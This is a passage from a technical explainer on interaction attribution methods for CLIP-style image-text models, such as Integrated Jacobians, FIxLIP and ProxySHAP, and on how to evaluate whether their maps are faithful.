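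The number of steps needed depends on the model and on the layer where the method starts. In one of the sentence encoders that Möller and colleagues tested in 2023, 50 steps brought the sum at layer nine to within about 0.005 of the correct total. Layer seven needed 1,000 steps for a similar error, and for earlier layers the sum had not begun to converge after 2,500. Another encoder of the same depth converged much more easily, with an error of about 0.01 at the input itself. For CLIP, a user can check the numerical error by comparing the sum of all the values with D, which is computed directly from the four scores. In the invented example, an error of 0.005 would be 4% of the total. This check doesn't measure the gap between D and the full score, which more steps cannot close.

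Moeller and colleagues start from the second-last hidden representation in each encoder rather than from the pixels. The line runs between the vectors that the reference and the real input produce there, so gradients pass through only a small part of the network. The total D is the same whichever layer they choose, but its distribution over the positions can change. By this depth, a patch's vector also contains information from other patches, which limits what we can learn from the map about the image region itself.

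Computing the values at the output representation does not work well either. In the 2023 tests on sentence encoders, Möller and colleagues found that 95% of the values for the best model's output representation were positive, while 38% were negative at layer eleven. In one example, the word "poorly" lowered the similarity of two sentences. The maps for layers seven and eleven showed this, but the output map did not.

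The sum also includes the class token's vector, which has no square on the patch grid. A heatmap leaves out this token's part of D, so the visible patches can add up to more or less than D.

None of this requires changes to the model's code. Moeller and colleagues use forward hooks, a feature of the programming library PyTorch that lets a user intercept the output of a layer while the network is running. The procedure for each encoder is as follows:

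1. Run the reference and store its vectors at the chosen layer.
2. Run the real input. When it reaches that layer, the hook replaces its vectors with a batch of N mixtures of reference and input.
3. Let the rest of the network process the batch, and compute the gradient of each output dimension with respect to the mixtures.
4. Average the gradients over the batch and multiply them by the difference between the input's vectors and the reference's.

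Multiplying the results for the two encoders gives the map. Moeller and colleagues have released their code under the name exCLIP.

### Interaction-CAM as the one-step version

Interaction-CAM, which Sammani and colleagues published in 2023, is a simpler way to combine gradients from both encoders. Moeller and colleagues show that it follows from their formula when N = 1 and both references are zero:

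A(i, j) = aᵢ [ Σₖ ∂gₖ(a)/∂aᵢ · ∂hₖ(b)/∂bⱼ ] bⱼ

With N = 1, the only point on each line is the real input, so Interaction-CAM uses the gradients there without averaging. The zero references are vectors of zeros at the chosen layer, not the vectors that a black image or a padding caption would produce. Interaction-CAM is the two-input counterpart of multiplying a gradient by its input. That multiplication is also the core of Grad-CAM, a widely used method for drawing heatmaps of what an image classifier responds to.

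If both encoders were linear, the gradients would be the same everywhere and averaging them would make no difference. Integrated Jacobians with zero references would then give the same map as Interaction-CAM, and both would reduce to the earlier formula xᵢ yⱼ (Uᵢ · Vⱼ). With nonzero references, the two maps would differ because Integrated Jacobians multiplies by a − r_a and b − r_b instead of a and b.

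The number of steps matters when an encoder is nonlinear. Suppose the image encoder is g(x) = x² and the text encoder is h(y) = y, with both inputs equal to 1 and both references 0. The score is 1. Interaction-CAM assigns 2 to the single pair, while Integrated Jacobians assigns 1.02 with 50 steps and approaches 1 as the number of steps increases. In CLIP, whose encoders are far more complicated, the same kind of error can vary across the cells of an Interaction-CAM map and so change which pairs look most important. Moeller and colleagues found that Interaction-CAM did worse at locating the objects named in captions.

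BiLRP, Eberle and colleagues' method, also multiplies a backward calculation through one encoder by a backward calculation through the other. It uses relevance propagation, a set of rules for dividing each layer's output among its inputs, instead of integrated gradients.

### What a negative value means

A cell is the dot product G_p · H_t, so it is negative when the patch and the token shift their embeddings in opposing directions, each relative to its reference. Moeller and colleagues interpret many of the negative values as penalties for a mismatch. When a caption named two objects in the image, the value between one object's name and the other object's region was negative more than half the time.

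The tests on sentence encoders give reason for caution. In 2024 Möller and colleagues took 87 sentences containing "not" and compared each with the same sentence without it. The total contribution of "not" was negative, as one would expect, in only about 16% of cases for the unmodified model and 9% for the exact one. They also tried pairs such as "This house is pretty" and "This house is ugly". The opposite adjectives got lower values than synonyms, but rarely negative ones. These results may reflect the models more than the method, since sentence encoders are known to handle negation badly.

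The positive values in a map also sometimes added up to more than the highest possible total, even in the exact model. The negative values then have to bring the sum back down, and Möller and colleagues suspect that some of them fall on neutral pairs. The same can happen in CLIP. If the positive cells of the dog photograph's map add up to 0.20 and D is 0.12, the remaining cells must add up to −0.08, even if nothing in the image contradicts the caption.

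Shankar and colleagues set all negative values to zero for this reason and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. Of the normalisations they tried, this one worked best for predicting where people look. It is reasonable for comparing objects within one picture, but the values no longer add up to D, and a weak match can look as strong as a good one.

A value of −0.02 also doesn't mean that hiding the patch would raise the score by 0.02. Integrated Jacobians averages gradients while all the patches change together from the reference to the real image. Hiding one patch leaves the others in place, and the model may respond quite differently to that.

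## Estimating interactions by masking patches and words

Masking methods build an interaction map from scores alone. They hide some of the patches and tokens, record the CLIP score of what is left, and repeat this thousands of times with different selections. They then fit a simple formula that predicts the score based on which patches and tokens are visible, and the formula's pair terms make up the interaction map. This requires no gradients or access to the model's layers, so it works for any model that returns a score.

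The drawbacks are that masking requires many model runs and gives CLIP unusual inputs. CLIP's training data contain few photographs with half their patches blanked out, or captions with every third word missing, so the model's scores for such inputs may not reflect how it handles normal ones.

### InteractionLIME

*Model-agnostic visual explanations via approximate bilinear models* (Joukovsky, Sammani and Deligiannis, 2023) introduced InteractionLIME, an early method of this kind. It extends LIME, a 2016 method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple model, called a surrogate, to the original model's outputs for altered copies of the input.

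Moeller and colleagues rebuilt InteractionLIME to compare it with Integrated Jacobians. In their version, a vector z_a has a 1 for every visible patch and a 0 for every hidden one, and z_b does the same for the tokens. The average colour of the image replaces each hidden patch, and a padding token replaces each hidden token. The surrogate is

predicted score = z_aᵀ W z_b + c

W has one weight for each pair of a patch and a token, and c is a constant. The prediction is c plus the sum of the weights of all pairs whose patch and token are both visible. The fitted W is the interaction map.

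The fit minimises the weighted squared difference between predicted and actual scores. Each sample's weight is the average of two cosine similarities, one between the original and masked images and one between the original and masked captions. An input with a few missing patches therefore counts more than one that the model represents very differently from the original.

Moeller and colleagues used 1,000 masked inputs and hid each patch and token with a probability of 0.3. They found the fit sensitive to its settings and had to tune it extensively before it converged reliably. One reason may be that 1,000 scores cannot determine all the weights in W, which has 1,960 of them for 196 patches and a ten-token caption. Many versions of W then fit equally well, and settings such as the learning rate affect which one the fit produces. The method ranked caption tokens well but patches poorly. Moeller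 and colleagues suspect that 1,000 samples are plenty for ten tokens but too few for about 200 patches.

More samples would not fix a second problem, which is that the surrogate has no terms for single patches or tokens. Take an image with one patch and a caption with one word, and reuse the four invented scores from the Integrated Jacobians example:

| | Word visible | Word hidden |
|---|---|---|
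| Patch visible | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Patch hidden | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The surrogate predicts c in all three cases where the patch, the word or both are missing. With equal sample weights, the best c is the average of 0.15, 0.16 and 0.18, or about 0.163. The pair's weight is then 0.31 − 0.163 = 0.147. Some of that weight comes from the separate effects of the patch, which raises the score by 0.01 without the word, and the word, which raises it by 0.03 without the patch.

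### The masking game in FIxLIP

FIxLIP adds the missing terms. Baniecki and colleagues describe the task using cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a group's payoff among its members. The patches and tokens are the players, and a mask M is the set of visible players. The payoff ν(M) is the model's score for the image and caption with everything outside M hidden.

Baniecki and colleagues hide a patch by setting its pixels to zero after the usual colour normalisation, which for CLIP produces a greyish square rather than a black one. To hide a token, they use the text encoder's attention mask, which stops the other tokens from attending to it. The start, end and padding tokens always stay in place and receive no values. They checked that the score with everything hidden stays about the same for captions of different lengths, since it would be a poor starting point if it depended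 on how many empty positions a caption had.

FIxLIP approximates all these scores with one formula:

ν(M) ≈ e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

The first sum runs over the visible patches and tokens, and the second over all pairs of them. These include pairs of two patches and pairs of two tokens. In the example with one patch and one word, there are four scores and four unknowns, so the formula fits exactly:

- constant: 0.15
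- patch alone: 0.16 − 0.15 = 0.01
- word alone: 0.18 − 0.15 = 0.03
- patch and word together: 0.31 − 0.16 − 0.18 + 0.15 = 0.12

The interaction is 0.12, compared with 0.147 from InteractionLIME's surrogate. It is the same four-term difference that Integrated Jacobians divides among pairs, with hidden parts replacing the reference inputs. The published code gives larger numbers because it explains the score after it is multiplied by the model's learned scale, which is about 100 for CLIP, so an interaction of 0.12 appears as about 12.

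### What the masking probability changes

A real image and caption have far more masks than terms, so the formula cannot match every score. Baniecki and colleagues choose the values that minimise a weighted sum of squared errors over all masks. For n players, the weight of a mask is

p^|M| (1 − p)^(n − |M|)

where |M| is the number of visible players. This is the probability of getting the mask M if each patch and token is visible with probability p, independently of the others. With p = 0.5 all masks count equally. A higher p favours masks that leave most of the input visible, and a lower p favours sparse ones.

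The pair values that minimise this error are known in game theory as weighted Banzhaf interactions. Each is an average of the four-term difference over different surroundings:

eᵢⱼ = average over T of [ν(T + i + j) − ν(T + i) − ν(T + j) + ν(T)]

T is a random selection of the other patches and tokens, each included with probability p. The value for a patch and a word therefore depends on how often the rest of the input is visible.

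Suppose the frisbee covers two patches, and its match with the word "frisbee" adds 0.12 to the score. In one model, either patch is enough to produce the match. The first patch then adds nothing when the second is already visible, so its value with the word is 0.12 × (1 − p). In another model, the match needs both patches, and the value is 0.12 × p. The table shows these values, along with the average number of visible players for an input of 196 patches and 30 tokens:

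| | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible players, out of 226 | 68 | 113 | 158 |
| Value if either patch is enough | 0.084 | 0.060 | 0.036 |
| Value if both patches are needed | 0.036 | 0.060 | 0.084 |

With p = 0.5, the patch gets the same value in both models. With p = 0.7, it gets a lower value if it is redundant and a higher one if it is necessary. All these values are correct, but they measure slightly different things, so a published map needs to be labeled with the p used.

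Baniecki and colleagues argue for the option of raising p, which reduces masking, because heavy masking makes images unrecognisable and captions ambiguous. They tested p values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which all require the same amount of computation.

Even at p = 0.7, the probability that all 226 players are visible is about 10⁻³⁵, so in practice the fit never includes the score of the complete input, which is the one the user wanted to explain. The fitted terms therefore need not add up to that score. In the model where either frisbee patch is enough, the terms for p = 0.5 predict 0.135 for the complete input, although the match adds only 0.12. FIxLIP explains how the model scores partly hidden versions of the input, and a user can check how well this explanation applies to the complete input by comparing the sum of all terms with the actual score.

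### Banzhaf and Shapley weights

Shapley interactions are the better-known alternative, and Baniecki and colleagues offer them as a variant of FIxLIP. Shapley and Banzhaf interactions weight the masks differently. With Banzhaf weights and p = 0.5, nearly all the weight falls on masks that show about half the players, because there are so many such masks. Shapley values give the same total weight to every number of visible players, so nearly empty and nearly complete inputs also influence the result. The Shapley version of the fit also has to match the score exactly when everything is visible and when nothing is, so its terms add up to the score being explained.

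Baniecki and colleagues still prefer Banzhaf weights for two reasons. The user can set how heavily to mask by choosing p. Patches are also masked independently of tokens under Banzhaf weights, so one can draw masks for the image and the caption separately, which reduces computation. It is unknown whether Shapley weights can be split this way.

### Converting pairs to single values

A user who wants an ordinary heatmap can compute one from the fitted terms. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the first-order value of a patch or token i is

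eᵢ + p Σⱼ eᵢⱼ

The sum runs over all other patches and tokens. In the small example with p = 0.5, the patch gets 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.07 and the word gets 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.09. Calculating the patch's value directly gives the same result, because the patch adds 0.01 when the word is hidden and 0.13 when it is visible, for an average of 0.07.

With p = 0.7, the patch would get 0.094 and the word 0.114. These add up to 0.208, but the score rises by only 0.16 between showing nothing and showing everything. So first-order Banzhaf values are useful for ranking patches and words, but they do not divide the score into shares.

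### Combining masked images with masked captions

FIxLIP estimates the terms by drawing random masks, computing their scores and solving a least-squares problem. The plain version draws a new mask for the whole input each time, so every score requires running the image encoder and the text encoder once each.

A dual encoder allows an approach that takes less computation, because the image embedding doesn't depend on the caption. For example, 1,000 masked images and 100 masked captions take 1,100 encodings, but pairing every image with every caption gives 100,000 scores. Once the encodings are done, each score takes only a dot product. Baniecki and colleagues call this the cross-modal estimator.

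The 100,000 scores provide less information than 100,000 independent ones, because each masked image appears in 100 of them and each masked caption in 1,000. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the estimate of the squared error is still correct on average. Its variance is between that of an estimate from 100,000 independent masks and roughly that of an estimate from 91, which is slightly fewer than the number of masked captions.

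The range is wide because the benefit depends on where the errors come from. If the formula's errors depended only on which words are visible, the 1,000 images would add nothing, and there would be 100 independent observations. If the errors depended mostly on particular combinations of patches and words, the extra scores would be nearly as useful as new samples. The proof concerns the error for a given set of values and does not directly bound the uncertainty of any one cell in the interaction map.

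Reusing masks also limits which terms the fit can determine. A term for two words depends only on the masked caption, so 100 captions provide at most 100 different conditions for estimating 435 word pairs. Patch-word terms are better constrained because each masked caption appears with 1,000 different images.

In their experiments, Baniecki and colleagues choose how many masked images and masked captions to use based on the number of patches and tokens. For a total of 2²¹ scores, with 196 patches and 30 tokens, their rule gives about 9,460 masked images and 222 masked captions. Fewer than 10,000 encodings therefore produce about 2.1 million scores.

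### The number of terms and the cost

For an input of this size, the complete formula has 25,652 terms:

| Kind of term | Number |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1 |
| Single patches and tokens | 226 |
| Pairs of a patch and a token | 5,880 |
| Pairs of two patches | 19,110 |
| Pairs of two tokens | 435 |

Only 5,880 of the 25,425 pairs join a patch to a word and so belong in an interaction map. Another 19,110, about three quarters of the total, join two patches. These patch pairs are still useful because they show when two patches are redundant, as in the frisbee example, but even 9,460 masked images are too few to determine all their interactions.

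Baniecki and colleagues therefore use one of two shortcuts for models with 16-pixel patches. By default, they calculate first-order values, which takes little compute, then keep the 72 players with the largest values and estimate interactions only between pairs of these. For 196 patches and 30 tokens, this keeps 62 patches and 10 tokens. Of the resulting 2,556 pairs, 620 join a patch to a token, so the map covers about a tenth of its original cells.

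This filter can discard interactions that the map is meant to show. If a patch strongly supports "dog" and counts just as strongly against "frisbee", its first-order value may be close to zero. The filter would then drop the patch, and both interactions would be missing from the map.

The other shortcut keeps all 5,880 pairs of a patch and a token and leaves out all other pairs. Because FIxLIP hides each player independently, omitting them does not change the ideal values of the remaining pairs, as long as the single terms stay in the formula. It only makes the estimates noisier. Omitting the single terms does change the pair values, as in the InteractionLIME example.

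Baniecki and colleagues measured the running time on SigLIP 2 with 32-pixel patches. The cross-modal estimator made the model runs more than 20 times faster, but the whole procedure only about five times faster, because it also includes drawing the masks and solving the least-squares problem, steps they had not optimised. In their main experiments, they used 2²¹ scores for the Banzhaf version, 16 times as many as the 2¹⁷ they used for the Shapley version, which cannot reuse encodings in this way. The two versions took about the same time.

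FIxLIP is still slow compared with first-order gradient methods, which take about a second. Integrated Jacobians needs no sampling but can require a lot of memory. When Baniecki and colleagues ran its code on CLIP with 16-pixel patches, captions longer than 24 tokens exhausted the memory of 40-gigabyte graphics processors.

### Fitting trees instead of a linear formula

Baniecki and colleagues suggested sparse regression, which sets most terms to zero, as one way to make FIxLIP more efficient. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxySHAP, a later method that follows a similar idea with decision trees.

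ProxySHAP first trains a set of decision trees to predict the score from the mask. Each tree reaches a predicted value through a series of tests, such as whether a certain patch is visible and then whether the word "frisbee" is. ProxySHAP then computes the trees' interactions exactly, with a formula that adds up the contributions of their end points. Two players can have a nonzero interaction only if some path through a tree tests both. The trees therefore mainly capture pairs that helped predict the scores, while linear regression has to estimate every pair.

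This matters most when there are few scores. With 72 players, the linear formula has 2,629 terms, so 1,000 scores are not enough to determine it. Thies and colleagues tested 200 captioned photographs with 1,000 to 100,000 model calls, far fewer than the original 2.1 million scores. They measured how well each explanation identified the selections of patches and tokens with the highest and lowest scores. ProxySHAP did better than FIxLIP's linear regression for both sizes of CLIP, in about the same computing time.

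The trees only approximate the model, so their interactions can differ from the model's even when the budget is large. Thies and colleagues also tried estimating the trees' remaining errors from the same scores and correcting for them. For CLIP, this took about ten times as long and did not improve the results. They recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 players, because its noise grows with the number of players.

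### Grouping word fragments by grammar

Another way to reduce the number of terms is to hide several tokens together, such as the four fragments of "saddle embolus". In July 2026, Rymarski and colleagues published ParseFIxLIP, which does this for BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-style model for medical images.

ParseFIxLIP runs the caption through a parser, a program that works out which words depend on which. It then treats each group of related tokens as one player, so a mask either shows the whole group or hides all of it. The image patches stay as they are. Rymarski and colleagues compared four ways to form the groups:

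- keep the tokenizer's fragments
- join fragments into whole words
- join the words of each noun phrase, such as "the right kidney"
- join words with their modifiers throughout the sentence, following the parser's tree

For the caption "CT angiogram with saddle embolus", the raw word fragments gave a scattered explanation that put a large weight on "angiogram", the type of scan. Joining the fragments into words made the result readable but still split "saddle" from "embolus" and favoured "angiogram". The tree-based grouping treated "saddle embolus" as one unit and gave it most of the importance.

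That looks more useful to a radiologist, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is more faithful. The model may rely on "angiogram", because many captions of such scans contain the word.

One could also estimate the fragments separately and add their values, but whether this gives the same result as grouping them first depends on p. Suppose a patch matches "saddle" with a value of 0.12, but only when both "sad" and "dle" are visible. Grouping the fragments first gives 0.12 for every p. If they are estimated separately with p = 0.5, each gets 0.06 and the sum is also 0.12. With p = 0.7, each gets 0.084 and the sum is 0.168, while with p = 0.3 the sum is 0.072.

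Rymarski and colleagues tested the groupings on 128 short captions from a collection of radiology images, using the fitted terms to predict the scores of masked inputs. For the two groupings that join several words, the median rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was close to 0.9, and the median adjusted R² was above 0.7. Adjusted R² measures how much of the variation in scores the formula explains, with a penalty for each additional term. Both groupings did better than the raw fragments.

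On captions of more than 30 words, they used 50,000 masks per caption. The raw version had more than 70 players, while the tree-based grouping reduced the input to fewer than 15 concepts. The two versions had comparable ordinary R² values, but grouping had a much higher adjusted R², which was negative for the raw version on two captions. Most of this advantage therefore comes from the penalty for extra terms. The two versions also predicted different scores, because grouping never leaves a caption with half a phrase missing. Grouping may fit better partly because its scores are easier to predict.

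A second test hides and reveals parts of the input in the explanation's order and measures the area between the two score curves. On captions of fewer than ten words, the tree-based grouping averaged 0.79 and the raw fragments 0.73, a small difference compared with the reported spreads of 0.41 and 0.34.

The grouping also depends on the parser. In one example, it separated "breast" from "nodule", although the two words together describe the finding.

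On the long captions, the raw fragments did slightly better in the hiding-and-revealing test. Rymarski and colleagues suggest that the fragments capture the model's scattered responses to adverbs and background details, which grouping is meant to smooth out. If so, the fragments are harder to read but account more completely for what affects the score.

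## Whether the maps describe what the model computes

Researchers test an interaction map by changing the image or caption and checking whether the score moves as the map predicts, because a trained CLIP model has no list of correct pair values to compare the map against. In such tests, Moeller and colleagues found that Integrated Jacobians ranked image patches far better than competing methods, while Baniecki and colleagues found that it predicted the scores of masked inputs poorly. The two groups hid different things and used the maps to predict different quantities.

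### Removing patches or words in order

In conditional deletion, the tester leaves the caption complete and removes the image's patches one at a time, starting with the one the map ranks highest. The model scores the remaining image against the caption after each removal, and the result is the area under the curve of these scores. If the map ranks the patches well, the score falls early and the area is small. Conditional insertion adds the highest-ranked patches first, so a larger area is better. The same tests work for words, with the image left complete.

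Moeller and colleagues ran these tests on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. One of their models was a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION, a public collection of web images with text, which they had fine-tuned on COCO. These are its areas, which are comparable only within a column:

| Method | Image deletion (lower is better) | Image insertion (higher is better) | Text deletion (lower is better) | Text insertion (higher is better) |
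|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 65.94 | 113.35 | 4.32 | 9.26 |
| InteractionLIME | 83.43 | 86.48 | 4.05 | 9.89 |
| Random order | 85.04 | 85.18 | 7.52 | 7.47 |
| ITSM, hidden form | 88.88 | 87.53 | 7.41 | 6.72 |
| Interaction-CAM | 91.39 | 80.21 | 7.86 | 7.77 |
| ITSM, output form | 101.35 | 69.01 | 6.28 | 7.82 |

Only Integrated Jacobians clearly beat a random order on images. InteractionLIME did slightly better on text, but with OpenAI's original model the two methods were almost equal on text. Integrated Jacobians still beat a random order on images with that model, with a deletion area of 16.33 against 20.47.

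The output form of ITSM did much worse than random on images. Removing the patches it ranked highest lowered the score less than removing patches at random, so its ranking is informative but inverted. This is consistent with the inverted patch maps that Schaffer and colleagues measured in many contrastive models.

However, conditional deletion does not test whether a map pairs words with the right regions. Ranking the patches requires one number per patch, so the tester has to add up each patch's values over the whole caption. In the example of the dog and the frisbee, models A and B had the same row sums although they paired the words with opposite regions. A map that mixed up the pairs could therefore score as well as the correct one.

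### Testing combinations of patches and words

Baniecki and colleagues adapted deletion and insertion to interaction maps by hiding patches and words together. For each number k of visible parts, they search for the selection that the explanation predicts will score highest and the one it predicts will score lowest. They then run the model on both and add up the differences:

AID = Σₖ [ν(best selection of size k) − ν(worst selection of size k)]

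AID is the area between the insertion and deletion curves, and ν is the model's score for the visible parts. A random explanation has an AID of 0 on average. There are too many possible selections to try all of them, so a greedy search builds each one a part at a time.

This measure does depend on the pairing. Suppose someone uses model B's map to explain model A and looks for the best combination of one region and one word. They would choose the frisbee region with "dog", which has a value of −0.02 in model A. With model A's own map, they would have chosen a pair with a value of 0.10.

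One of Baniecki and colleagues' example pictures shows a smiling man and child in a restaurant. With about three quarters of the input deleted, FIxLIP's selection for the lowest score kept the words "man", "child" and "smiling" but hid the two faces, and the score fell below that of a completely hidden input. A first-order method cannot be used to find such mismatches, because it gives each word the same value whether or not the matching region is visible. The first-order selection kept the word "restaurant", and the score stayed near the average.

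Baniecki and colleagues also measure the p-faithfulness correlation. They draw 1,000 random masks in which each patch and word is visible with probability p, and for each mask they add up the explanation's terms for the visible parts. The measure is the rank correlation between these totals and the model's scores for the masked inputs, so an explanation has to rank the inputs correctly but need not predict their scores. An explanation does better on this measure if it captures everything that affects the score, including the separate effects of single patches and words.

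The test used 1,000 COCO pairs and OpenAI's ViT-B/32 model. Integrated Jacobians, Grad-ECLIP and GAME (an older heatmap method based on attention) reached correlations of only about 0.5. FIxLIP had higher correlations and a higher AID than all three. For each p, the FIxLIP version fitted with that p had the highest correlation.

The choice of p affected how well the explanations carried over to masks drawn with a different p. FIxLIP fitted with p = 0.7 did much better on masks drawn with p = 0.3 than FIxLIP fitted with p = 0.3 did on masks drawn with p = 0.7. In the deletion test, p = 0.7 worked better while less than half of the input was missing, and p = 0.3 worked better after that.

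### Why the two evaluations disagree

Moeller and colleagues' areas are for models with 196 patches. The AID comparison with Integrated Jacobians covers only the model with 49 patches, because the code ran out of memory on longer captions with the larger model.

Baniecki and colleagues think Integrated Jacobians ranked the selections badly because its map contains only patch-word terms. It leaves out the effects of single patches and words, and interactions within the image or within the caption. The invented scores from the earlier examples show how much this can matter:

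| Visible parts | Actual score | Total from the pair term alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and word | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Word only | 0.18 | 0 |
| Patch only | 0.16 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0 |

The pair value of 0.12 is exactly right, but it cannot rank the last three rows, so the rank correlation is 0.77 instead of 1. With many patches and words, pair values can miss many more separate effects.

Conditional deletion hardly penalises this omission, because the caption stays complete. In the example, revealing the patch while the word is visible raises the score by 0.13, of which 0.12 is the interaction. A map of interactions alone can therefore rank patches well for a complete caption but fail to predict scores when much of the caption is missing.

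The correlation also favours FIxLIP by design. FIxLIP chooses its terms to minimise the error on masks drawn with probability p, and the test draws new masks and hides the parts in the same way. Memorising old scores would not help, because the masks are new, but a method built to divide up a different quantity is at a disadvantage. InteractionLIME may have had a similar advantage in Moeller and colleagues' text tests, since it fits its values to captions with missing tokens.

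To test how much of the low correlation comes from the missing terms, a researcher could keep the pair values from Integrated Jacobians, fit only the other terms to the masked scores, and measure the correlation again. The pair values would be sound if the correlation rose to FIxLIP's level, but if it stayed low, they would not describe how the model responds to masking.

The fair test depends on what the map is for. Conditional deletion suits finding which parts of a photograph support a given caption. Integrated Jacobians does well on this test, though Moeller and colleagues did not compare it with FIxLIP. The correlation suits predicting the score after both words and regions are removed, and a map that shows only pairs is a poor tool for that.

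Neither test establishes whether the model matches "frisbee" to the disc. Conditional deletion does not measure the pairing, and an explanation can raise its correlation by getting the effects of individual regions and words right. AID comes closer, but these individual effects also influence its score.

Baniecki and colleagues also chose the 1,000 pairs that each CLIP model scored highest. Their results therefore provide little evidence about weak matches, which may matter most to a user investigating a search engine's mistakes.

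### Masked inputs and edited captions

When hiding a patch lowers the score, the model may have lost evidence, or it may be reacting to an unfamiliar grey square. FIxLIP's high correlation does not show which is happening, because the fit and the test use the same kind of masked input. If grey squares distort the scores in a regular way, a good fit will reproduce the distortion. Raising p helps, but even at p = 0.7 the masks hide 30% of the patches on average. Baniecki and colleagues list other ways to hide words, such as deleting them or replacing them with a token for unknown words, and these could lead to different maps.

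Moeller and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by replacing one object in a caption with another plausible one, which leaves a normal sentence. They edited 100 COCO captions by hand and generated a larger set from templates. They checked whether both the score and the map's total for the object's name and its region fell.

| Captions | Score fell | Map total for the object fell |
|---|---|---|
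| COCO, edited by hand | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Generated from templates | 89.1% | 74.1% |

The COCO result is good evidence that the map changes in the right direction when the caption changes realistically. For the template captions, in at least 15% of cases the score fell but the map's total for the object did not. The change may have appeared in other cells of the map, or the reference terms, which also depend on the caption, may have changed. The test does not check the size of the changes, and it changes only the caption, not the image.

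### Patches that already contain information from elsewhere

Integrated Jacobians usually starts from the second-to-last hidden representation, where each patch's vector already contains information from other positions. The vector at the frisbee's position may contain information about the dog, and vectors at the lawn's position may contain information about the frisbee. Moeller and colleagues acknowledge that these vectors are not strictly tied to the input at their position.

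The deletion test partly checks whether the hidden vectors still correspond to the image patches at their positions, because it ranks the vectors but removes the patches. If they didn't correspond, the ranking should have done about as well as a random one. The area was 65.94, compared with 85.04 for a random order, so much of the correspondence survives. But this is an average over many patches and images, so it cannot confirm that any one cell of a map corresponds to the pixels beneath it.

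Starting from the input itself would remove the doubt, but Moeller and colleagues say this takes a great deal of computation. FIxLIP avoids the problem by hiding patches before the network processes them. A user of Integrated Jacobians can similarly test a single important patch by covering it in the image and checking whether the score changes.

### What an attribution does not imply

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit. It applies to first-order methods with two properties:

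- Completeness: the values add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for the reference, or its average output if there are several references.
- Linearity: if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's value depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

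Suppose a user wants to know how the model behaves near the actual input, for example whether increasing a feature would raise the output or leave it unchanged. The user applies some rule that decides between these two possibilities from the feature's attribution value. Sensitivity and specificity measure how reliably the rule recognises each possibility in the worst case over all models under consideration. The theorem states that

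specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves equality, so no such rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof assumes that the reference is not too close to the actual input and that the models considered include enough piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

A model with one feature shows why. Let the feature be 0 in the reference and 1 in the actual input, and let the output start at 0. All three of these models give the feature a value of 0.12:

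| How the output changes from 0 to 1 | Effect of slightly lowering the feature from 1 |
|---|---|
| Rises to 0.12 by the halfway point, then stays flat | None |
| Rises steadily to 0.12 | Output falls |
| Rises to 0.20 by the halfway point, then falls to 0.12 | Output rises |

The attribution measures the total change from the reference to the input, while the user wants to know the slope at the input. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any attribution value and any behaviour near the input, one can construct a model that has both.

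This applies to heatmaps from Integrated Jacobians. Adding up a patch's values over the caption gives exactly its integrated gradients value for the image's score with the real caption minus its score with the padding caption. The theorem does not directly cover FIxLIP's Banzhaf values, which are not complete and describe patches that are either visible or hidden. But FIxLIP has a similar gap, because its values average over heavily masked inputs and need not describe the effect of small changes to the complete photograph.

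The choice of reference matters for the same reason. Integrated Jacobians compares the photograph with a black image, while FIxLIP replaces patches with grey squares. A dark patch is close to black but not to grey, so the two methods could give it different values even if both describe the model accurately.

The theorem describes a worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for models trained in the ordinary way. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to predict how the output would respond to a change in one feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing. Simpler methods such as plain gradients sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did clearly better on images. The image features were single pixels, which are much smaller than CLIP's patches, so the image result may not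 apply to CLIP.

The theorem is compatible with the deletion results. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that completeness and linearity cannot guarantee success in general, but a ranking can still work for a particular task on particular models, as Moeller and colleagues showed theirs does. A map that passes the deletion test could still mislead someone who wants to know how the score would change if the frisbee were a different colour.

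Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it, which takes little computation with CLIP. To test whether the disc and the word "frisbee" interact, a user could edit the disc out of the photograph, replace "frisbee" with "stick" in the caption, and compute the score for all four combinations, which requires encoding only two images and two captions. Several edits would be better, because any single edit can leave traces that affect the score.

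### Matches that involve three parts

To connect the colour red with the right shape in the caption "a yellow cylinder and a red cube", a model must respond to the cube's region, the word "red" and the word "cube" together. Researchers call this attribute binding. A map of region-word pairs has no cell for this three-way combination.

Suppose these three parts add 0.12 to the score, but only when all of them are visible. FIxLIP has no term for three parts, so it spreads the effect over the pairs. With p = 0.5, the third part is visible half the time, so each pair gets half the effect, 0.06. A second model in which each pair adds 0.06 by itself, and nothing depends on all three parts, would have the same pair values. The single terms would differ, but they could be made to match too by giving each part in the second model an effect of its own.

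Integrated Jacobians doesn't separate the effect either. It computes the value for the region and "red" while "cube" is in the caption, so that value includes the influence of "cube".

CLIP's training does not guarantee that it learns such connections. In *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) model a caption as a sequence of tokens that partly depend on content shared with the image. Under their assumptions, they prove that some text encoders reach the best possible training loss but cannot tell a correct caption from one with certain words swapped, replaced or added. The proof does not show that training produces such encoders.

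Tests on real models suggest that the problem occurs in practice. In *Flow-CLIP*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave CLIP pairs of captions that differ in which object has which attribute. On computer-generated scenes, CLIP's accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. They point out that a wrong caption can still get strong token-patch matches, because the objects and attributes it names are all in the image.

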